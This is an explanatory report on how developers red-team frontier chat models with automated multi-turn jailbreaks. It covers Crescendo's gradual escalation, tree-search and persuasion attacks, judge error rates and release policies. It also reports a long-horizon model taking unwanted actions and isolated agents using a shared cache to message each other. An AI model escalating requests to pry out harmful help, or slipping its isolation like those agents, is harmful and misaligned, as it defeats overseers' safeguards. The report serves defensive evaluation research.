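# Testing frontier AI models with automated multi-turn attacks, and what the results mean for release decisions

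## What are multi-turn attacks, and what does a developer decide before release?

A multi-turn attack is an attempt to get an AI chat model, over several messages, to give help it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time) attack their own models this way before release, and outside researchers do the same. In an automated attack, a second AI model writes the attacker's messages, so testers can run far more conversations than a human team could. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model to everyone, limit who can use it, wait until its safeguards improve, or withhold it.

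### How a chat model reads a conversation

By default, the program that calls a chat model sends the whole conversation again with each new message, because the model does not retain it between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains this for Claude models. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes requests to its models as "independent and stateless" and uses a knock-knock joke as its example. When the user answers the model's "Who's there?", the program has to resend the user's opening line and the model's question along with the answer.

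When the tenth message arrives, then, the model is reading nine earlier messages from the user and nine replies of its own. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, write the process as

$$r_t \sim V(\cdot \mid q_t, H_{t-1})$$

where *V* is the model under attack, *q* the newest message, *r* the reply, and *H* the history of everything before it. An attack succeeds if, at some turn within a fixed limit, a judge scores the result at or above a chosen threshold. In a test with only one message, *H* holds at most the developer's standing instructions. Over several turns the history becomes part of the attack, and as *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models against such attacks, points out, the model itself helps to build it.

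### Why a refusal may not hold

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, from which it learns chemistry, biology, programming and much else. They then use refusal training, which rewards the model for declining dangerous requests or giving only the safe part of an answer. The model keeps most of its knowledge. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the result as a gap between what the model "can" do and what it "will" do. A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets the model to provide help that its safeguards should prevent.

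A model may refuse a request outright but respond differently when the attacker spreads the request's purpose over several messages. This is partly because no single message reveals the purpose, so a safeguard that checks mainly the latest message detects little wrong. Also, a model taught to refuse mostly with isolated requests has had little practice with harmful aims that emerge gradually. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that read both text and images, found that models trained this way lost over 40% of their safety when testing moved from single messages to conversations. It is less clear how the context weakens refusal. According to *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), most research has concentrated on showing that the attacks work, and less has examined how they work.

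Long conversations can weaken safeguards even when nobody is attacking the model. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI reported that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that went against the safeguards.

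The conversation history can also help the defender. A request that looks ordinary on its own may be concerning if earlier messages showed signs of harmful intent, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to make that connection. In the company's internal tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These tests imitated people whose intent became clearer over time, whereas attackers have reason to hide theirs. OpenAI said only that it might later explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety.

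### The main distinctions, in a password game

Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, can illustrate the different kinds of test without harmful content. The game gives a chat model a secret password, and the player tries to coax the model into revealing it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million players have sent over 40 million prompts and password guesses since May 2023.

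In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one message and the model gives one reply. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker continues the conversation and can build on the model's replies. An attack is static if its messages are fixed in advance, and adaptive if the attacker reads each refusal and changes the next message accordingly. Whether an attack is adaptive doesn't depend on its length. A fixed script of ten messages is multi-turn but static. An attacker who opens a new conversation after every refusal, with a better message each time, is adaptive even though each conversation has only one turn.

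The attacker may be a person or a model. In an automated test, the attacker model writes the messages, the target model answers them, and a person or another model judges whether the answer was harmful. Gandalf hardly needs a judge, since the player either has the password or does not. It is much harder to judge whether a reply about chemistry gives dangerous help.

Most studies report an attack success rate, or ASR. This may mean the share of attacks that succeed or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeds, and these can differ widely. If players make ten attempts at each of twenty passwords and obtain ten of the passwords once each, the rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of passwords. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the attempt budget, which is the number of tries, turns, queries or dollars the attacker could use.

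Some jailbreaks work once, on one request. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain, though each study sets its own cut-off for "most". A held-out attacker is an attacker model that the developer uses for testing but did not use in training the target's defences. Developers test this way because a target may have learned to resist the attackers used in its training without resisting others, so testing with those same attackers could overstate how strong its defences are.

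Attacks that adapt to a defence succeed far more often than static ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one. Their success rate was above 90% against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences protect a model against commands that an outsider hides in the material it reads. Against these, static attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The team also ran an online competition with over 500 participants, in which human attackers succeeded in every scenario and the static attack used for comparison succeeded in none. These results assume an attacker with ample computing power. The team wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how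 hard it was to break, and a developer deciding on a release has reason to care about both.

### Crescendo and the human attackers of 2024

The best-known early multi-turn attack, Crescendo, came from Microsoft in April 2024. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes it as a conversation that moves towards a forbidden request in small steps that each look harmless. The researchers tried it by hand on ten tasks and seven systems, including the GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama models of the time, with at most four attempts per task. The attack failed in one of the seventy combinations of task and system.

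They also built a tool that ran the attack automatically, using GPT-4 to judge the replies and then check its own judgements. It outperformed earlier techniques by 29 to 61% on GPT-4 and by 49 to 71% on Gemini Pro. They noted that benchmarks at the time covered only single-turn jailbreaks. A multi-turn benchmark is harder to build because each message depends on the target's last reply, so nobody can write the whole conversation in advance and reuse it on another model. Multi-turn tests are therefore usually adaptive as well.

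Later the same year, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and testing, studied human attackers in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They recruited experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to attack four defences for a small Llama 3 model. The test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Up to three people tried each request independently, for at most 30 minutes each, and human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked the successes. For comparison, the team used six automated single-turn attacks.

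| Defence | Human multi-turn attacks | Any of the automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own test) | 0% (developers' own test) |

The study's headline result was that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had single-digit attack success rates under automated attack. That describes LAT and CYGNET well, but RR held up better than the headline suggests, and DERTA was already weak against the automated attacks. The change in ranking may be a more lasting result. CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attack, but the human red-teamers broke it more often, so scores on the easier automated test did not show which defence was better.

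Li and colleagues at Scale AI advised caution in comparing the human and automated columns. The human attacks were conversations and the automated ones were single messages, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from using people and how much from using several turns. A later experiment comes closer to separating the two. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined circuit breakers, the technique behind the RR defence, which alters a model's internal activity to make harmful output less likely. Earlier work had put the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks against it at 3.8%. An automated version of Crescendo, with up to ten turns and a limited number of retries, scored 54.2%. The scoring model's judgments of success did not always match the researchers', so the exact figure is uncertain,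 but the gap is wide even without a human attacker.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers protect a model at two levels. Model-level safeguards are the resistance trained into the model itself. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitors and account controls around it. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had both in 2025: trained refusals, classifiers that automatically blocked responses that went against that training, and human reviewers who could ban accounts when a user appeared to be planning to harm others.

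A test may cover the trained model, the product with its filters, or both, and the same conversation can count as a success against one but not the other. The Scale AI study added no filters, so its results describe only the trained model. In two of Crescendo's recorded successes, the Gemini model complied but its response triggered an output filter. Russinovich and colleagues confirmed these results by calling the model without the filter, and counted them as successes. That is fair as a measure of the model, but a customer using the filtered product would have had a different experience.

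System-level safeguards also differ in how much conversation history they can inspect. The *SoK* survey by Li and colleagues separates monitors that inspect one turn, a whole conversation, or several linked conversations. The first two cannot detect a purpose that an attacker has split across separate chats. For its distress cases, OpenAI uses a short, temporary note of safety-relevant facts, which the model can consult in a later conversation.

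Each added safeguard can cause over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking a legitimate request. A defence that blocks everything is secure but useless. In the password game, one version of a level relied on stricter instructions to the model, another on a search for forbidden text, and a third on a second model that checked the exchange. When Pfister and colleagues resent players' final prompts to all three, only 14.5% failed against every one, so the defences were catching different attacks. A level that combined them let through between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached it, depending on the task. The researchers warned that combining defences this way may also block many legitimate users. The stricter instructions also made ordinary answers noticeably shorter, even when the model refused nothing.

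### From a capability threshold to a release

Most leading developers have published a policy on when a model is too dangerous to release with ordinary safeguards. These policies usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger protection. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, applies to a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds.

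The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. The requirement can also apply before a model reaches the threshold. As its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI strengthened safeguards, expanded testing and brought in outside experts, and it later applied the same principle to cyber-capable models such as Astra.

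The developer then has to gather two kinds of evidence. Capability tests measure what the model can do at its best. Jailbreak tests, including multi-turn attacks, check whether someone without permission can get the model to use those capabilities. A model with little dangerous knowledge may be safe to release even if it is easy to jailbreak. Safeguards that hold up against persistent attackers may be necessary for a very capable model. Developers usually summarize both sets of results in a system card, the safety report published with the model.

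After testing, the developer can release the model generally with any safeguards its policy requires, restrict it to its own staff or selected customers, or switch off certain functions. It can also delay release while it repairs a weakness and tests again, or withhold the model altogether. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies. Companies make these commitments themselves and revise them. Anthropic's original policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with a substantially different version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

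A developer can also change its decision after the model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, took unwanted actions the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Nobody had jailbroken the model, but a developer can take much the same steps when a model fails a jailbreak test.

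According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a committee of the company's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A developer can tie that decision to a release gate, a test result that the model must meet before it is released or made available to more people. "Sufficiently minimised" is not yet specific enough to be a release gate, because it doesn't define which attacks the safeguards must withstand, how many attempts an attacker gets, or how many successes are too many.

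## How does an automated multi-turn test work?

Before running an automated multi-turn test, the tester must decide which harmful requests to try, how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as a success. As Ulurmak and Kurban note in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety, jailbreak success depends on the attempt budget, the judge and the defences in place. Two competent testers can therefore attack the same model and report very different success rates.

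### From request to score

The test runs the attacker, target and judge in a loop. The attacker starts from one harmful request, and the judge scores each of the target's replies before the attacker writes its next message. When the judge reports a success or the attacker reaches its limit, the program moves on to the next request.

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran such a loop against ten models from eight developers. TEMPEST is an automated attack, published earlier that year, that conducts several conversations side by side and concentrates on the promising ones. The replication's protocol had six steps:

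1. **Choose the requests.** Young used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Sixty concern illegal activities such as malware and fraud, and there are ten each on misinformation, hate speech, violence and privacy.
2. **Assign the roles.** DeepSeek V3.1, a large Chinese model, wrote the attacks and also served as the main judge.
3. **Set the limits.** Each request got up to six parallel conversations, with up to five turns in each.
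4. **Run the conversations.** The judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 for harm. The program dropped conversations with low scores and continued the rest.
5. **Stop.** The attack on a request ended as soon as one reply scored 10.
6. **Count.** A request was a success only if some reply had scored 10. Scores of 8 or 9 went into a separate count of partial successes.

The study's ASR therefore counts requests and not conversations, and it ranged from 42% to 100% across the ten models.

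The actual number of attempts per request is less clear than the protocol suggests. Six conversations of five turns allow at most 30 replies per request, but the query counts for GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, come to about 80. The published settings also allow up to 12 active conversations, each of which can branch again, and this may explain the difference. The study's "average turns to jailbreak" also exceeds the five-turn limit, reaching 22.7. The averages match the number of stored attacker messages divided by all 100 requests, including those that never succeeded, so they measure the attacker's effort rather than the length of a successful conversation. Query counts are a better basis for comparing this budget with another study's. They total 97,501 for all ten models, at a cost of about $2,400.

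### When the attacker is the weak part

An attack may fail because the target resisted or because the attacker model did its job badly. The most basic problem is that the attacker usually has safety training of its own and may refuse to take part. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. If a test counts those refusals as failed attacks, almost any target will look robust.

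Owiredu-Ashley responded by training a Llama model to write attacks and tested it on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The trained attacker still refused to write an attack three times, all in conversations with Gemini. Each refusal used up a round, so Gemini faced only 38 attacks in 41 rounds and looked slightly more resistant than it was. A tester who logs attacker refusals separately can repeat the lost rounds or leave them out of the rate.

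An attacker can also lose track of its goal. In earlier runs of up to 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's attacker began to abandon the harmful request after about 15 turns and copy the target's friendly tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights. Its training had consisted of single-message attacks, which may explain why it handled a long history of polite replies poorly. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and explicitly instructed the attacker to stay on task. A high turn limit is weak evidence of a demanding test unless someone has checked that the attacker was still attacking near the end.

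Some successful attacks mean little even when the attacker has kept to its task. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's automated attacker, gives the example of a user message that already contains the harmful material and asks only for a superficial change, such as a translation. The target's reply gives the user nothing materially new. OpenAI's program rejects these attacks, along with any that do not resemble a plausible user conversation. Without such filters, an attacker that learns from its score could learn to rely on such attacks.

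### Keeping trials separate

Each trial should start from the same conditions. This is easy when testing the target model alone, because a new conversation has an empty history. A complete product is harder to reset, since its monitors may retain data from earlier conversations and its account controls may already have flagged the tester.

Whether to clear that memory depends on what the test is meant to measure. Clearing it shows how the safeguards handle one isolated conversation, while keeping it shows how they handle a persistent user, whose record would in practice carry over between attempts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that links activity across conversations. The people attacking it could open a fresh session while the monitor kept its evidence, or clear the evidence as well.

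A model provider can also end a test early by suspending the tester's account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how reliable judges are, excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. The trials completed before a suspension may not represent the full set that was planned.

Parallel runs must also be kept from interfering with one another. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an AI agent tried to extract a hidden piece of text from other models. The software locked shared files so that simultaneous sessions could not corrupt each other's records, and it hid the secret from the agent even after a successful attack. A researcher also read every transcript to check that the agent had not cheated. The agent was designed to keep notes on what it learned. If such notes carry over from one target to the next,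 later targets face a better-prepared attacker, so the order of testing can affect the comparison.

Isolation between runs can fail on a large scale. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation of hacking ability in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared software cache and used it as a message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages in six days. That evaluation measured capability, not refusals, but parallel jailbreak tests also count each run as independent evidence, and runs that share information are not independent.

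### How much depends on the judge

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated evaluators the same replies to a single-turn attack on two small Llama models. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. A human annotator working from written criteria found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One evaluator found the newer model clearly more vulnerable, while another's results weakly suggested the opposite.

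The success rate also depends on the cut-off score. Using one judge's scores on a five-point scale, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. The TEMPEST replication used a strict cut-off, counting only 10s, but this does little to prevent overcounting if the judge gives top scores too easily.

Judges miss some harmful replies and flag some harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated verdicts with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models raised fewer false alarms, but they caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, so a developer using the worst of them could miss almost all of a model's failures.

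To check DeepSeek's verdicts, Young compared them with those of Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, on a random sample of 500 conversations. The two agreed on 78.8%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because two judges who both call most conversations harmful will often coincide. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. The replication's kappa was 0.537, usually called moderate, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54% of the sample.

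DeepSeek alone flagged harm in 74 conversations and Llama Guard alone in 32, a net difference of 42, or 8.4% of the sample. Young calls DeepSeek's tendency to flag harm more often "conservative", accepts that the reported success rates may be slightly too high, and concludes that this strengthens the findings.

That reasoning is backwards for the main finding. The study argues that most of the tested models are highly vulnerable, and a judge that over-reports harm makes this conclusion easier to reach, so over-reporting can't make a high attack success rate more credible. It does strengthen any claim that a model resisted, because the judge reported no harm despite its tendency to over-report it. Over-reporting can also be the safer error for a developer who would rather delay a sound model than release a weak one.

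The size of the error is unknown, because nobody labelled the conversations by hand. Llama Guard, the reference, also overcounted successes in the study by Wan and colleagues. It flagged 20 replies that the human annotator did not count as successes, and missed only 3 of the 48 that the annotator did. If it overcounted similarly in the replication, DeepSeek over-reported by more than 8.4 points. DeepSeek V3.1 was also one of the ten targets, so in that test the same model wrote the attacks, answered them and scored the answers. The broad result probably holds, because subtracting 8 or even 15 points from an attack success rate near 100% still leaves a model that usually fails, but differences of a few points between models do not mean much.

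### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A tester can use human labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and then adjust the result. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took the first step in *AI Security Leaderboard*, for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. Their automated judge scored each reply on compliance with the request, relevance, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. A reply counted as a success only if it passed the thresholds for all three scores. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 replies by hand.

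The judge agreed with the final human labels on 89% of the 600 replies. It wrongly flagged as successful 8 of the 354 replies that people considered unsuccessful attacks, a false positive rate of 2.3%. It missed 58 of the 246 that people considered successful, a false negative rate of 23.6%. When two people labelled the same replies, their agreement had a kappa of 0.80, so the human labels were fairly consistent, though not perfect.

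These error rates may be slightly too low. After the first round of labelling, reviewers who saw neither verdict rechecked the 84 replies on which the judge and the human disagreed. They changed 18 of the human labels, which lowered the false negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6% and the false positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3%. Rechecking only the disagreements can remove apparent errors, but it can't uncover mistakes that the judge and the first labeller shared.

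The correction follows from what a judge's flags contain. Some are real successes that it caught, and the others are failed attacks that it flagged by mistake. If θ is the true success rate, *p* the observed rate, α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate, then

$$p = \theta(1-\beta) + (1-\theta)\alpha$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI judges. With FAR.AI's overall error rates, an observed success rate of 20% becomes (0.20 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236), or about 24%. The corrected rate is higher because the judge missed more successes than it falsely reported. The error rates are also estimates, and using the ends of their 95% confidence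 intervals gives a corrected rate between about 20% and 27%.

The same observed 20% means different things in different domains:

| Domain | False positive rate | False negative rate | An observed 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 7.6% | 19.0% | 17% |
| Cyber | 0.0% | 11.4% | 23% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2.2% | 22.9% | 24% |
| Explosives | 1.2% | 26.9% | 26% |
| Biological | 0.0% | 33.3% | 30% |

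The biology figure is especially uncertain because it is based on only 20 replies that people had labelled unsuccessful. The judge flagged none of them, but the confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 16%.

False positives matter most when a model is robust. Suppose 1% of attacks on a target succeed. A judge with FAR.AI's overall error rates would flag about 3% as successful, and three out of four flagged replies would be false alarms. If the observed rate were 2%, the formula would return a negative number, so false alarms alone could account for every reported success. A developer who wants to show that a model almost never fails therefore needs people to read the flagged replies, because no formula can identify which ones are real.

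### Why error rates do not travel

A judge's error rates can be measured once and reused for other models if its mistakes depend only on whether a reply is truly good or bad, and not on which model wrote it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this condition on exam questions, using a measure of judge quality equal to the denominator of the correction formula. A value of 1 means a perfect judge, and 0 means that its verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, so its error rates for one model could not be reused for the other.

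Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models produced a high-confidence result that the better model was worse. In some simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the uncorrected one.

Jailbreak tests vary the model, the attack and the subject matter, often all at once. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used 6,642 human-verified labels to show that judge accuracy changes with each of these. When the attacker asked directly for the harmful content, one widely used judge was right on 45% of one model's replies and 58% of another's. The title exaggerates how bad judges are in general, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Those replies are much harder to classify than plain refusals, but they are also the ones that determine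 the success rate.

FAR.AI's figures come from static attacks, some with scripted follow-up messages, and an adaptive attacker may draw out different kinds of replies. The 200 sampled replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real successes, so the sample can't show how often the judge would miss a success against the most resistant models, where a miss would matter most. A tester with a new target, attacker or domain needs a new labelled sample.

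### What happens when the test stops at the first success

Error rates such as FAR.AI's describe a single judged reply, but a multi-turn test gives the judge many chances to be wrong about the same request. Take the 30 replies that the replication's stated limits allow. If each harmless reply had a 2.3% chance of a false flag, and the errors were independent, then the chance of at least one false success would be

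$$1 - 0.977^{30} \approx 0.50$$

A model that never gave harmful help would appear to fail on half the requests. The real figure would differ, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar replies and because DeepSeek's own false positive rate is unknown. Still, the error rate per request can be high even when the error rate per reply is low, and the problem grows as the test allows more attempts.

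False negatives do less damage than false positives in this design. If the judge misses a real success, the attack usually continues and the judge may detect the next one. However, a program that drops low-scoring conversations could abandon a successful one.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that a judge's false flags can change which attack looks best. One method in its tests tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply. On one model, this method had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false flags. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. This would also help distinguish a request that succeeds nearly every time from one that succeeded once by luck.

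### Scoring every turn

Scoring each turn shows how a conversation reached its outcome, which a single verdict of success or failure leaves out. Under a single verdict, a target that refuses four times and then complies counts the same as one that gives full help at the first message. Owiredu-Ashley used a five-point scale: 1 is a firm refusal, 2 a softer one, 3 general information, 4 detailed help and 5 complete help. Three models scored each reply, the median became the score for that turn, and a jailbreak required at least two scores of 4 or more.

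The experiment covered only 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Three of those jailbreaks came on the first message. In the fourth, the target refused firmly and then gave detailed help on the second turn. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied at first but settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. If sustained pressure had been weakening the models' resistance, the scores should have risen.

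This pattern is at most suggestive, because the test ran only one conversation for each pairing of request and model. The attacker's training in single-message attacks may also explain it, since the attacker may have used its strongest attack first and had little to add afterward. A stronger attacker could produce a different curve against the same models.

Turn-by-turn scoring can also miss harm spread across several replies, which multi-turn tests are meant to find. Owiredu-Ashley's judges saw only the latest reply. If a target gives away a dangerous procedure in pieces, each reply might deserve only a 3 even though the whole conversation deserves a 5. A judge that also reads the full conversation can catch this.

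### How much do the extra turns contribute?

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, approached this question by replaying attacks. They took a successful conversation, removed the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation where the target wrote fresh replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that reaches the original score again:

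$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_k \geq v - \epsilon\}$$

Here *v* is the score the original conversation reached, ṽ is the score when only the last *k* messages are replayed, and ε is the drop in score the researchers allow. If a five-turn attack still works with only its last two messages, its effective horizon is 2.

In 111 successful five-turn attacks on a Llama model, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the original length, or between two and three messages. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks worked with the last message alone. Much of the early conversation was therefore unnecessary once the attacker had found the right later messages. The method may overstate this somewhat, because a target's replies vary from run to run and a short replay can succeed by chance when several are tried. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get firmer estimates.

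Even when the effective horizon is short, a longer test may be needed to find the attack, because the attacker may have used the early refusals to work out what to ask later. A replay begins with that search already done. The same study gives direct evidence that longer searches find more. The researchers ran two automated attacks on six models for five turns, then gave each failed attempt up to five more. The extra turns raised the average success rate by 8.8 percentage points for one attack and 14.2 for the other. When the attacker kept earlier messages more selectively, the same number of extra turns added 17.4 and 19.2 points. A test that stopped after five turns would have recorded all of those requests as resisted.

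## How often do current models fail these tests?

In the main comparisons published in 2026, attack success rates ranged from under 1% to 88%. In a December 2025 test, the rate was 100% for some models. The newest models have some of the lowest rates, but the tests used different requests, attempt limits and judges, so the lower rates alone don't show that models have become harder to jailbreak.

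### The newest models, one attempt at a time

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs its own benchmarks on new models and publishes the results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on two tests of jailbreak resistance, one about chemical weapons and one about biological weapons. Both measure the chance that a single attempt breaks the model's safeguards. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons in a report dated 18 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in a report from the day before, had rates of 1.4% and 2.9%, and GPT-6.2 Sol had 2.3% and 3.3%.

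These rates combine single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so they can hide a weakness to multi-turn attacks. For example, if one attack in ten were multi-turn and all the successes came from those, a combined rate of 1.4% would mean that 14% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded.

Gray Swan collects many of its attacks through public contests in which people try to break models whose names they don't know. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, success rates per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In one set of contest figures, participants broke a model 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8% of the time, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, averaging about 133 successes each. Gray Swan counted every user message as an attempt in these figures, so a ten-message conversation that ended in a jailbreak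 would count as one success in ten.

Gray Swan also sells automated red-teaming software and a filter that blocks attacks on AI products, which gives it a commercial interest in how buyers see the risk. It keeps its benchmark questions private so developers can't train on them.

Artificial Analysis, best known for ranking models by capability, published a second comparison on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* introduced its Safety Index, which combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis developed to check whether a model's refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons, and leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

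The index also includes harmless requests of the same type, because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. Its score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. The score is useful to someone choosing a model, but it can't replace a multi-turn success rate, because a model could improve its score by answering more harmless questions while remaining just as easy to jailbreak.

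Artificial Analysis tested closed models through their developers' own services and ran open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without safety filters. This setup is a reasonable picture of what an attacker faces, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. However, a difference in failure rates between a closed and an open model may come from the filters rather than the models' training.

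### A newer version can be easier to jailbreak

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a case where a new model version apparently resisted attacks less well than the one before it. The study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.

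The study ran two kinds of attack at full scale against all three models. One was a tree search, in which an attacker model wrote several versions of a request, read the replies and developed the most promising versions. The other sent a single persuasive rewording of a request and did not use the reply. Neither held a long conversation with the target, so the study measures adaptive attacks more than multi-turn ones. An automated scorer flagged possible successes, and five judge models from different companies reviewed them. An attack counted as successful only if at least four judges agreed.

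| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One persuasive message, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

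Attacks succeeded most often against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. This is partly because Fable 5 often returned nothing, and an empty reply can't be harmful. When Franco counted only the attempts that received a reply, Fable 5 lost most of its advantage under tree search. It kept its advantage against the single persuasive message, which still succeeded almost 14 times as often against Fable 5.1.

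The comparison has a serious weakness, which Franco acknowledges. The attacker model changed between the two rounds of testing, so Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker than the other two models did. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks about equally, but the gap between the Fable models was large for persuasion and "exactly zero" for tree search once empty replies were excluded. The study's results contradict the claim of a zero gap, since the tree search rates were 9.74% and 12.07%. A stronger attacker also might not help both attacks equally, because a tree search gives a weak attacker several chances to correct a poor message, while a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well the attacker writes it the first time.

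The scorer that guided the tree search changed too, and this may also have made Fable 5.1 look weaker. A search can stop when the scorer reports a success. The judges rejected about 40% of the successes reported against Fable 5, so some of those searches may have stopped before finding a real one. They rejected only about 6% of those reported against Fable 5.1. Franco considers the direction of the result more reliable than its size, and says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker, which nobody has yet done, would settle the matter.

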